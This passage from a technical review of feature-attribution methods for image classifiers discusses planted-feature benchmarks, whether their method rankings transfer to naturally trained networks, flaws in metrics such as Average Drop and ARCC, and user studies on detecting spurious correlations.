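### The case for reporting whatever the model uses

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposite position in their 2026 framework and use the model ground truth, even for models that rely on undesirable correlations. On this view, a method that gives $x_2$ a score of zero has failed to describe the model. If a user wrongly concludes that $x_2$ is a sign of the disease, the mistake is in the interpretation.

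Showing $x_2$ on the map is useful in practice because errors in measuring it can change the model's predictions. Suppose the sensor measuring $x_2$ develops a fault and always reads 2 units too high. The model's output becomes −1 when the label is 1 and −3 when the label is −1, so it always predicts −1 and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. An engineer would not learn of this weakness from a map that showed only features related to the label.

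Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value in the table above depends on the application. They tested both on a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, by changing each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal values than by conditional ones. However, in their logistic model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average, so the experiment illustrates what marginal values measure but could hardly have favoured conditional ones.

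In their second application, they searched for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version recovered more of those genes because it spread credit among correlated genes, instead of crediting only those the model happened to select. In a separate test on a model that predicted mortality, it also gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use.

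Being "true to the data" in this sense therefore differs from the rule Haufe and colleagues propose. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model never sees, and they also credit suppressors. The choice between the two versions doesn't always matter in practice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports negligible differences between them in a fairness check on income predictions.

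### Which answer a user needs

A developer deciding which inputs to delete, or predicting the effect of a sensor failure, needs the model ground truth. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs to know which features are related to it, so a map that highlights a suppressor would be misleading. Haufe and colleagues are right about the scientist's case, although a single model's map may still omit related features that the model ignores.

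A loan applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs to know how the model uses each feature. If the aim is to make repayment more likely, a map of the features the model uses is not enough, and neither is a map of the features related to repayment, because a feature can be related to an outcome without causing it. For example, a blood glucose reading is related to diabetes, but altering the reading would not cure anyone.

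A regulator checking for discrimination needs both kinds of information. Suppose $x_2$ represents a patient's sex, the normal level of a medical marker differs between the sexes, and the disease is equally common in both. The model $x_1-x_2$ uses sex to remove that difference, so its predictions are independent of sex. Deleting sex from the inputs would leave only $x_1$, and the predictions would then depend on sex. A map that highlights sex could lead the regulator to demand the wrong correction, while a map that gives sex zero would not show the adjustment that makes the model fair in this respect. The covariance score is useful here if the regulator reads it as a measure of whether predictions vary with sex.

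Wilming and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that combining the two standards may help people looking for shortcuts, by keeping only features that are both related to the label and highlighted by a conventional method. This would exclude $x_2$, but if the test for a relation to the label examined one feature at a time, it would also exclude both shapes in the exclusive-OR task.

### What would change in the planted-object tests

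A planted watermark can be a shortcut in one dataset and a suppressor in another. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put the same translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. It appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. They trained 25 networks in each setting. The table gives the networks' average AUC.

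| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark as a sign of a dog. The data-side mask would therefore include the watermark for that group and exclude it for the other two. The model-side mask might include it for all three. A network trained on balanced watermarks may subtract the mark to detect the animal underneath, the same calculation as $x_1-x_2$. Clark and colleagues say correcting such a network would be unnecessary and could make it worse. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on images that had one, so the watermark affected their output too.

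All five attribution methods gave watermarked areas roughly twice the average importance, whatever the training set. In the comparison between the first two groups of networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this measure, and the training set explained only 2% or 3%. The first group scored slightly higher with every method, so all five would pass a test of relative importance like BAM's. But the difference is too small to help a user decide whether a watermark is a shortcut.

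Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to how conspicuous a feature is. Their strongest evidence comes from retraining the networks with the colour code reversed, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels. Performance hardly changed, but three of the methods now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Part of this shift may come from a change in what the methods compare the image with. If a method measures contributions relative to zero, as Integrated Gradients usually does, its reference picture changes from black to white, and a pale watermark differs less from white.

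In BAM, the data-side rule would leave the main masks almost unchanged, because objects are informative for the object model and uninformative for the scene model, as Yang and Kim intended. The model-side mask for the scene model is less certain. The network might treat the green in a backpack as evidence of vegetation, and other parts of the backpack might cancel that effect. Restoring the original scene would remove both effects at once and might barely change the output, just as removing the noise leaves $x_1-x_2$ unchanged. A faithful map could then show positive and negative scores that cancel within the object. BAM discards the negative scores, so it would count the positive ones as a false positive.

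For the ten dog models, the data-side rule would forbid a map from highlighting the dog only when the dog appeared in every class. At $k=0.9$ the dog still carries a little information about the scene, so the rule would permit highlighting it, even though removing the dog didn't lower that network's accuracy. The rule limits what a map may highlight but doesn't establish that the network uses the features it permits.

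When the labels in Zhou and colleagues' relabelled images are fully random, the data-side mask is the region that the planted change can affect. One of their changes dims the centre of the photograph. A network could compare the centre with the edges to distinguish a dimmed photograph from a naturally dark one. The brightness of the edges is unrelated to the label, but it helps the network judge how bright the centre would normally be. High accuracy proves that the network needs the centre, but doesn't rule out that it also uses the edges. The model-side mask might therefore extend beyond the altered region, and some of the attribution that Zhou and colleagues counted as misplaced could be correct.

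## Whether benchmark results carry over to naturally trained models

People usually want attribution maps for naturally trained models, which have no planted features to check the maps against. Benchmark results are useful for these models only if they carry over. Researchers might infer that a method that fails an easy planted test will also fail on natural models, that a method that passes deserves trust there, or that the ranking of methods will stay the same. Each inference needs its own evidence. Some benchmark papers don't claim any of them. *XAI-Units*, for example, states that it aims to provide a controlled environment and does not try to replicate real-world scenarios.

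### Why failures usually tell more than passes

The argument behind BAM is that a method that fails the test, by giving a high score to a pasted dog that hardly affects the network, is unlikely to do better on ordinary photographs, where many more things could mislead it. Passing is weaker evidence about how a method will do on ordinary photographs, because they may contain difficulties that the test left out.

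Failing a planted test can be strong evidence that a method is unfaithful for natural models, even when passing is only weak evidence that it is faithful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of methods give faithful maps for natural models, and that 95% of these pass a planted test, along with half of the unfaithful methods. A method that passes then has a 45% chance of being faithful, up from 30%, and one that fails has a 4% chance.

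This depends heavily on the 95%. If the planted feature is so peculiar that only 60% of faithful methods pass, a method that fails still has a 26% chance of being faithful, not far below the initial 30%. The argument therefore requires a test that is easy for attribution methods, and a test that is easy for people and for the network may still be hard for them.

For example, many image networks take 224-by-224-pixel images, and Grad-CAM often explains them on a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a network relies entirely on a small, conspicuous watermark, 16 by 16 pixels, that lies within one cell. Grad-CAM could put all its attribution in that cell, spread evenly, and still have only a quarter of it on the watermark. It would miss a threshold of 0.5 despite highlighting the right cell.

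Objects in photographs are usually larger than those in rendered scenes, and Grad-CAM looks much better on them. In the rendered scenes of CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM put only 9% of its attribution on the object the question was about, compared with 49% for the plain gradient. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which the object filled 18% of the picture on average. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM put 58% of its attribution on the object and the plain gradient put 44%. The two studies used different networks, and nobody knows how much ResNet-50 relied on the objects. But it might be a mistake to reject Grad-CAM because of its results on the rendered scenes.

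Hand-built networks can be unusually hard for attribution methods because their outputs change abruptly. In *XAI-Units*, gradient times input on logical OR and the faulty version of DeepLIFT both had far larger errors on hand-built networks than on trained ones. The fault in DeepLIFT was real, but the size of its error on hand-built networks was a poor indication of how much the fault would affect a trained network.

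SMERF's black background creates a different problem. Kim and colleagues gave its pixels a value of zero, so any method that multiplies by the input gives the background an attribution of exactly zero. This applies to gradient times input, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation described earlier, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation don't multiply by the input, so any faint background scores remain. These three methods did badly even under the one-object rules, and part of their failure may come from the black background, which ordinary photographs don't have.

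A failure is more likely to carry over when its cause is also present in natural models. Guided Backpropagation did poorly when BAM compared the ten dog models because its maps barely changed from one model to the next. Its maps also barely changed when researchers randomised the weights of a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the problem isn't specific to pasted dogs. But if a coarse map fails because the planted mark is tiny, that failure is weak evidence of how the method will do on a network that recognises large objects.

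### Making the planted images more realistic

One way to test whether results carry over is to make the artificial images gradually more natural. Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, trained new networks for all seven rules and repeated the tests. The networks were between 93% and 99% accurate. As before, the methods did worse when a rule combined several objects than when it depended on one. Scores also fell overall, and in each method's worst group of images, the share of attribution on the relevant objects was far below 0.5 even for the simple rules.

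They also tried backgrounds of random coloured pixels, which lowered the scores less than the stadiums did. From this they conclude that results on black backgrounds give a rough "optimistic upper bound" on how well a method will do in more complicated, realistic settings. On this view, success in a controlled test is necessary for success elsewhere but doesn't guarantee it.

That the pattern persists is good evidence that the difficulty with combined rules doesn't depend on a black background. The overall fall is harder to interpret. Replacing black pixels with a photograph removes the automatic zeros, so methods that had benefited from them would assign more attribution to the background even if they were no worse at telling the objects apart. The networks may also have used the pixels around an object to cancel the background underneath it. Some of the attribution outside the objects would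 then be correct, though SMERF counts it as misplaced.

The stadium backgrounds also make only part of the task natural. The relevant objects are still white letters and boxes, and the background carries no information about the label. In ordinary photographs, the surroundings often help identify an object, and the object itself has many interchangeable cues.

FunnyBirds reports that rendering its birds more realistically changed the results little, and concludes that its findings appear to translate to more realistic settings. The test supports this for lighting and surface appearance. But the more realistic birds still belong to invented species with five removable parts, so the test leaves out the differences that probably matter most, such as how many cues a network has to choose from and how they overlap.

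### Photographs with a measured answer key

Hesse and colleagues went further in 2024 with the single-patch test described earlier, which uses natural ImageNet photographs and classes with no planted features. They measured how removing each patch affected a fine-tuned network and used those effects as the answer key, as FunnyBirds does with parts.

They also ran the same 19 methods and variants on FunnyBirds, so of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to testing transfer directly. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50. FunnyBirds' correctness score is converted back into the rank correlation it is based on, so both columns use the same scale. The uniform baseline replaces Integrated Gradients' usual black image with random pixel values.

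| Method | Correlation, FunnyBirds | Rank of 19 | Correlation, ImageNet | Rank of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.12 | 3 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | Joint 5 | 0.24 | Joint 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.17 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 |
| RISE, black baseline | 0.15 | 2 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 15 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 10 | 0.07 | 15 |
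| RISE, uniform baseline | 0.10 | 9 | 0.07 | Joint 16 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 19 | 0.05 | 18 |

The published scores give a correlation of 0.67 between the FunnyBirds and ImageNet rankings of all 19 methods. Low scores carried over better than high ones, which fits the argument that failing a benchmark is more informative than passing it. None of the eight lowest-ranked methods on FunnyBirds reached the top seven on ImageNet, and the same two methods came last on both. Several methods in the upper half on FunnyBirds did poorly on ImageNet, including RISE with the uniform baseline.

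The evidence is thinner than the count of 19 methods suggests, because many of them are variants of one another. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, for example, have identical scores throughout. The FunnyBirds scores are also so close together that chance probably decided many of the ranks. Hesse and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients did best with a black baseline on FunnyBirds and with a uniform one on ImageNet, which suggests the best setting depends on the data. But the difference between the two baselines on FunnyBirds was only 0.025 on the benchmark's scale, and retraining a network changed scores there by up to 0.03. The preference for a uniform baseline on ImageNet is more secure, because the ranking hardly changed when they repeated the fine-tuning with other random seeds.

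The results also go against treating synthetic scores as a general upper bound, because 14 of the 19 methods had a higher correlation on ImageNet than on FunnyBirds. Natural images can be easier for a particular test, possibly because photographs contain patches of sky or grass that clearly matter less than the patches showing the object, whereas a bird's parts may all be fairly important or able to replace one another.

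The choice of test affected the rankings more than the choice of images did. Hesse and colleagues also scored the methods on ImageNet by removing progressively more of each photograph, in the order given by the attribution map, without fine-tuning the network to handle the removals. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the ImageNet ranking from removing single patches, compared with 0.67 between the FunnyBirds ranking and that same single-patch ranking. On the progressive test, Grad-CAM came joint first and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline came 18th. FunnyBirds presumably predicted the single-patch results better because both measure the effect of removing one thing at a time. The correlation of 0.67 is therefore good evidence that agreement with one definition of importance carries over, but weaker evidence that correctness in general does.

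### Whether the fine-tuned network is still the natural one

The single-patch test is run on a network that has had extra training, so its results apply to the original network only if the two work in much the same way. Hesse and colleagues removed a random patch from half of the training photographs and trained for 30 more epochs. ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.9% on complete photographs, but from 41.9% to 54.0% on photographs missing their most important patch.

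The probabilities that the two versions gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. Grad-CAM maps also differed much less between the two versions than between the two architectures. Individual units in the last convolutional layer responded to similar images before and after fine-tuning.

These checks show that the network didn't change drastically. But a network of a different design is a lenient standard of comparison, and using Grad-CAM to show that the networks rely on similar features assumes that Grad-CAM, one of the methods under test, is reliable. The gain of 12 percentage points on damaged photographs also shows that the network learned to make better use of the remaining evidence, which is the kind of behaviour that removing a patch measures.

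Fine-tuning changed the ranking of methods only moderately. In the single-patch test by Hesse and colleagues, the rankings from the original and fine-tuned networks had a correlation of 0.89. The order at the top did change. Grad-CAM scored 0.34 on the original network and 0.24 on the fine-tuned one, while Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline scored 0.26 on both. Someone explaining the original network therefore can't tell from this study which of the two to prefer, but can be fairly confident that both are better than gradient times input, which scored below 0.1 on both networks.

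### Rankings across different natural models

A benchmark's ranking would be most useful if methods kept roughly the same order on every natural model. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using the Meta-Rank platform. They compared eight methods on networks trained on ImageNet and on satellite, food and scene images. They deleted pixels in order of attribution score, from highest to lowest in one test and from lowest to highest in the other, and recorded how accuracy fell.

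The rankings were seldom strongly correlated, which was defined as having a rank correlation above 0.8. This threshold isn't extreme, since two rankings of eight methods would still have a correlation of 0.90 if first swapped with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth.

| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| The network's design | 18 | 2 |
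| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Whether high- or low-scored pixels went first | 9 | 0 |

Rankings from different stages of the same training run did agree. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the order was almost the same after 100, 150 and 200 epochs. So the disagreements in the table are probably not just random noise in the scores. They depend on the network, the data and the test.

Duan and colleagues combined 26 sets of results into one overall ranking, in which gradient times input came first and Integrated Gradients second. They argue that artefacts from deleting pixels should matter less when the test cases are more varied. Averaging would reduce the effect of artefacts that favoured different methods in different cases, but it would preserve a consistent bias towards one kind of map. Gradient times input came last of 19 in the progressive deletion test that Hesse and colleagues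 ran on ImageNet. The two studies used different networks and deletion procedures, so neither result refutes the other, but a user can't safely take either as a general ranking.

The statistical study *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* reached a similar conclusion using eight datasets and a wider range of metrics. Results varied substantially between datasets, even for the parameter randomisation test, which many researchers treat as a check of the method itself. DeepSHAP, which has a strong theoretical basis, did not always outperform the less computationally demanding DeepLIFT. The researchers recommend that users calculate the metrics for their own data and model. Users can't do this with BAM because its metrics work only with its own images, and the researchers left it out of the comparison for the same reason.

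Some evidence suggests that rankings of methods do carry over, at least between datasets. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) introduces a metric based on perturbing the image. Averaged over several network designs, the metric's top three methods differed by only one method across three datasets, one of them chest X-rays. The researchers regard this consistency as a merit, since attribution methods are supposed to work generally. But it is a merit only if the ranking is right, and a metric that scored smooth maps highly regardless of the network would also tend to rank the methods consistently.

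None of these three studies has an answer key, so their results may disagree because how well a method works depends on the network, or because the metrics are unreliable. Both explanations are probably partly right. FunnyBirds gives some support to the first, because its best method also changed with the network even though its removals are clean. Hesse and colleagues' results support the second, because rankings were fairly stable on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer once the networks had learned to handle missing patches.

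How well a method works can depend heavily on the network's design. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight ImageNet networks, including several recent kinds of vision transformer. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where identical rankings would score 1 and unrelated ones would average 0. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

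The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, which makes this figure difficult to interpret. On ResNet-50, eight methods scored at least 0.92, so small differences decided their order. A stricter measure, the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, gives clearer evidence. Nishankar and colleagues scored six methods this way. Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 with 0.58 but came last on EfficientViT-B2 with 0.27, while VarGrad scored 0.58 and 0.57 on the same two models. They attribute Grad-CAM's drop to EfficientViT's attention, which mixes information from across the image, so a location in the final layer no longer corresponds closely to the same location in the image.

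Neither measure establishes what the networks used, and EfficientViT may have relied more on the background. But the explanation is plausible, and it identifies an assumption that a planted benchmark could miss. A test that used only ResNet-50 would not reveal this problem, even with natural images. Most tests of BAM and its successors used convolutional networks, so their rankings are a particularly weak guide to newer designs.

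Other fields can measure transfer more directly when they can score results on real data. *SPBench* (2026), a benchmark for cleaning up seismic recordings, compares how methods rank on synthetic data with how they rank on field recordings. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 0.73 for removing random noise and 0.24 for separating overlapping signals. Every method scored better on the field data in the second task, even though the ranking carried over only weakly. Attribution research can't simply copy this design, because naturally trained models lack the known correct answers needed to produce the second ranking.

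### Using planted features to choose a metric

Researchers can also use planted features to find out which evaluation metrics work, then apply those metrics to natural models. This has an advantage over relying on a fixed ranking of methods, because users can recalculate the metric for their own network and images. A review cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found more than 400 metrics, grouped into 41 families.

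Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four metrics that compare attributions with changes in a model's output. They trained decision trees on pictures of simple shapes. A decision tree reaches its answer by checking one pixel after another, so they could list those pixels and treat the list as a perfect explanation. A good metric should give this explanation a perfect score, but none of the four did, and the best was 30% away from the expected value.

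The conclusion that the metrics are too unreliable for real use depends on the explanation being perfect. The tree certainly checked those pixels, but the explanation weights them by how much each check helped to sort the training data, which may not match its effect on a particular answer. A pixel can also be in the explanation because it was black. If a metric removes that pixel by making it black, nothing changes, so the metric will treat it as irrelevant even though the tree checked it. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect another disagreement about how to define importance.

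Faithfulness correlation, one of the four metrics, was also uninformative on photographs. It removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with each group's total attribution. When Nishankar and colleagues used it on ImageNet, the average scores for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09, and they found no statistical evidence that any method was better than another. They used fewer random groups than the standard setting, so using more might have revealed small differences.

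### Average Drop and ARCC

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, published in May 2026, uses planted shapes to compare metrics common in work on Grad-CAM and related methods. The researchers placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Because every class had the same range of backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate on backgrounds they hadn't seen in training, the researchers took the outline of the shape as the correct attribution map.

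One study ran ten attribution methods on four networks, measured how closely each attribution map matched the outline, and correlated this match with each metric's score. A metric that doesn't need an answer key is useful if it tends to give high scores to maps that also match the answer key well. The study repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using that benchmark's overall score instead of an outline.

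Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets. It multiplies the image by the map, which darkens low-scored areas, and measures how far the class probability falls. A small fall counts as good. By this definition, a map that contains no information can get a perfect result. If it gives every pixel a score of 1, the image doesn't change, so the probability doesn't fall.

An older combined metric, ADCC, tries to prevent this by adding two other measures. Complexity is the average score in the map, so it penalises maps that highlight everything. Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method explains the darkened image. ADCC takes the harmonic mean of coherency and of 1 minus each of the other two, which is low whenever any of the three is low. The researchers propose replacing Average Drop with ROAD, which compares the effect of removing high-scored pixels with that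 of removing low-scored ones and fills the gaps with noisy averages of the surrounding pixels. The result is called ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{complexity}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Consider a map that gives almost every pixel a score of 0.5, so that its complexity is 0.5. Suppose the network still recognises the darkened picture with full confidence and the method gives the same map again, so that Average Drop is 0 and coherency is 1. ADCC is then $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$, which is a good score even though the map is useless. ROAD will be close to zero, because the map doesn't distinguish important pixels from unimportant ones. If ROAD is 0.02, ARCC is $3/(1+2+50)$, or about 0.06.

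On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map like this scored about as well as real methods under Average Drop and ADCC but badly under ROAD and ARCC. This part of the result clearly carries over to natural models, because no answer key is needed to see that such a map is worthless. Other work supports rejecting Average Drop. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on a newer relative of Grad-CAM, omits Average Drop because of a flaw that other researchers identified in 2024.

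The case for ARCC as the best metric is weaker. It had the highest correlation with the answer key on the planted shapes, but on FunnyBirds it was no better than ROAD alone. Some of the planted shapes were very small, and a metric that rewards small highlighted areas will tend to agree with the answer key in those cases. If a naturally trained network recognises a beach from the whole scene, the same metric would penalise a correct map.

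One argument for preferring ARCC to ROAD is that ARCC responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. Raising every score in a photograph's Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one-eighth, which makes weak scores look much stronger, left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. This shows that ARCC reacts to the change, but not that the original map was more accurate, since nobody knows how important the weakly scored areas of that photograph were.

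A similar doubt applies to how the researchers use ARCC. They propose RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers of a network to produce a sharper one, and evaluate it on ImageNet with ARCC. RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes most of them smaller, so the refined maps usually highlight less of the picture, and ARCC rewards that whether or not the map is more faithful. The researchers acknowledge that their planted images lack the variety of natural scenes and plan to add other objects, backgrounds and partly hidden shapes.

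### Whether this solves the problem

A planted-feature benchmark can be used to choose a metric, which is then used to compare attribution methods on photographs. This avoids assuming that the best method on planted images is also the best on photographs, but it still requires assuming that the best metric carries over. Many metrics alter images, so their accuracy depends on how a network responds to images it never saw in training. A network trained on a few shapes may respond quite differently from one trained on ImageNet.

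An insertion test on the hand-built colour network described earlier became almost useless when the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours, even though the task and the correct maps had not changed. Validating the test on the stable version would therefore not have justified trusting it on the erratic one.

Small choices in a metric's design also matter. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that removal tests are sensitive to the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct class. For vision transformers, it recommends making the network ignore a patch instead of replacing its pixels. A metric that worked on planted images would need to be checked again if these choices changed.

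ROAD did well against both answer keys in the 2026 comparison. But when Duan and colleagues used it on satellite pictures with ResNet-18 and on food with Inception-v4, none of the rankings were strongly correlated. The rankings may have correctly reflected that different methods suit different networks, or ROAD may have been less accurate on one of the networks. Tests with planted shapes can't show which explanation is right, because they show only how ROAD behaves on networks trained to recognise those shapes.

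## Whether people can find a planted flaw

A benchmark can show that an attribution map covers a planted watermark, but whoever calculates the score already knows where the watermark is. To find an unsuspected flaw in a real network, a developer has to look at maps for the right images, notice something odd and work out what the network is doing. A map can match a mask closely and still not lead anyone to the flaw. Conversely, a map with only a quarter of its attribution on a small hospital tag would score poorly, but a bright spot in the corner of an X-ray might still make a radiologist suspicious.

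### Ratings of flawed dog classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues planted skies behind birds and bamboo behind dogs, in a study whose answer key Zhou and colleagues dispute. Adebayo's team also tested defects unrelated to backgrounds. They flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the error. A wrong label has no location in the picture for a map to highlight, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the methods. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction, suit this problem better. In a preliminary test on 50 examples, finding the bad label with them required checking an average of 11% of the training set.

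Another defect was a mismatch between the network and its input. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and compared its gradient maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The correlation between the maps' pixel rankings was almost zero (0.001), but the maps looked fairly similar (0.70), so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the mismatch.

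They then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The participants saw dogs of four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready to sell. One network was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as canyons for beagles and waterfalls for Saint Bernards. Another was trained on random labels, and a third had a re-initialised final layer. In another condition, a sound network classified breeds that were not in its training data.

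Participants firmly rejected the network trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, and mainly gave its wrong predictions as the reason. They also relied on predictions to judge the re-initialised network and the unfamiliar breeds. These conditions therefore provide little evidence about the maps, since anyone who can recognise a beagle can tell that the prediction "pug" is wrong without looking at the map.

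The planted backgrounds are more informative because the test pictures also had them and the network could name the breeds correctly. The table gives the mean ratings.

| Map method | Sound network | Network trained with planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, participants leaned towards rejecting the flawed network, although some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the sound one. For all three methods, most participants said the flawed network's maps did not highlight what they expected, so many noticed something odd but did not treat it as a reason to reject the network. Some of the doubts may have come from the images rather than the maps, since a beagle pasted into a canyon can look strange on its own, and no one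 saw the images without maps.

### Flaws that nobody has described to the user

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished flaws that users already suspect from ones they don't. They planted three signals: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each went with a single class in one of three tasks, which were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

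They also checked that the networks relied on the signals. For a signal that goes with class $j$, they took images that the network $f$ did not assign to $j$, added the signal and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with signal})=j\,\big|\,f(x)\neq j\big).$$

A network counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. A high score is better evidence that a network relies on the signal than accuracy on backgrounds alone, because it shows that the signal can override the rest of the picture.

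The study covered three types of explanation: attribution maps from four methods, TCAV and influence functions. For the maps, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity to make several comparisons:

- If the user knows the signal, the flawed network's map for an image with the signal should match a mask of the signal.
- If the user doesn't know the signal, and has only images without it, the flawed network's maps should at least look different from a sound network's. High similarity means that nothing would alert the user.
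- To measure false alarms, they compared a sound network's map for an image with the signal to the same mask. High similarity means that the map wrongly suggests a flaw.

The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown tag (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
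| False alarm for the tag (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known blur (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps matched a known tag moderately well but largely missed a known blur. False alarms make even the result for the tag less impressive. In the dog pictures, gradient maps from a network without the flaw matched the tag's mask slightly better (0.76) than those from a network that relied on the tag (0.71), so a user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network relied on it.

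Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can't reliably reveal an unknown signal, but their similarity scores support this only weakly. Their scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and most of the scores for the unknown tag are in or near that range, so the two networks' maps did differ, except with Guided Backpropagation. This difference still might not help a user, because two sound networks might differ as much, users seldom have a sound network to compare with, and a difference in the maps for untagged images doesn't indicate a tag.

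TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them as concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly. Influence functions had a similar limitation. For a tagged image, the flawed network's most influential training images included more tagged ones, but a user would have to choose a tagged image and then notice what the influential images had in common.

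In most planted-feature tests, the evaluator already knows about the feature, and so picks images that contain it, explains the class that goes with it and measures attribution in the right place. Suppose instead that a developer doesn't know about a tag that appears in 1% of a hospital's images, and looks at attribution maps for 50 random ones. The chance that none of the 50 has the tag is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, and in that case even a perfect attribution method would show nothing unusual.

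Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, using one of three explanations or, as a control, the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
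|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the flawed network. Among those who knew what to look for, only the TCAV group rejected it. All three explanations lowered the uninformed participants' median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3, and the study marks these results as statistically significant. With influence functions, the sound network also got a 3, so that drop looks more like general doubt than detection of the flaw. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people more hesitant about the flawed network than about the sound one, but a company would still be able to use a network with a median rating of 3.

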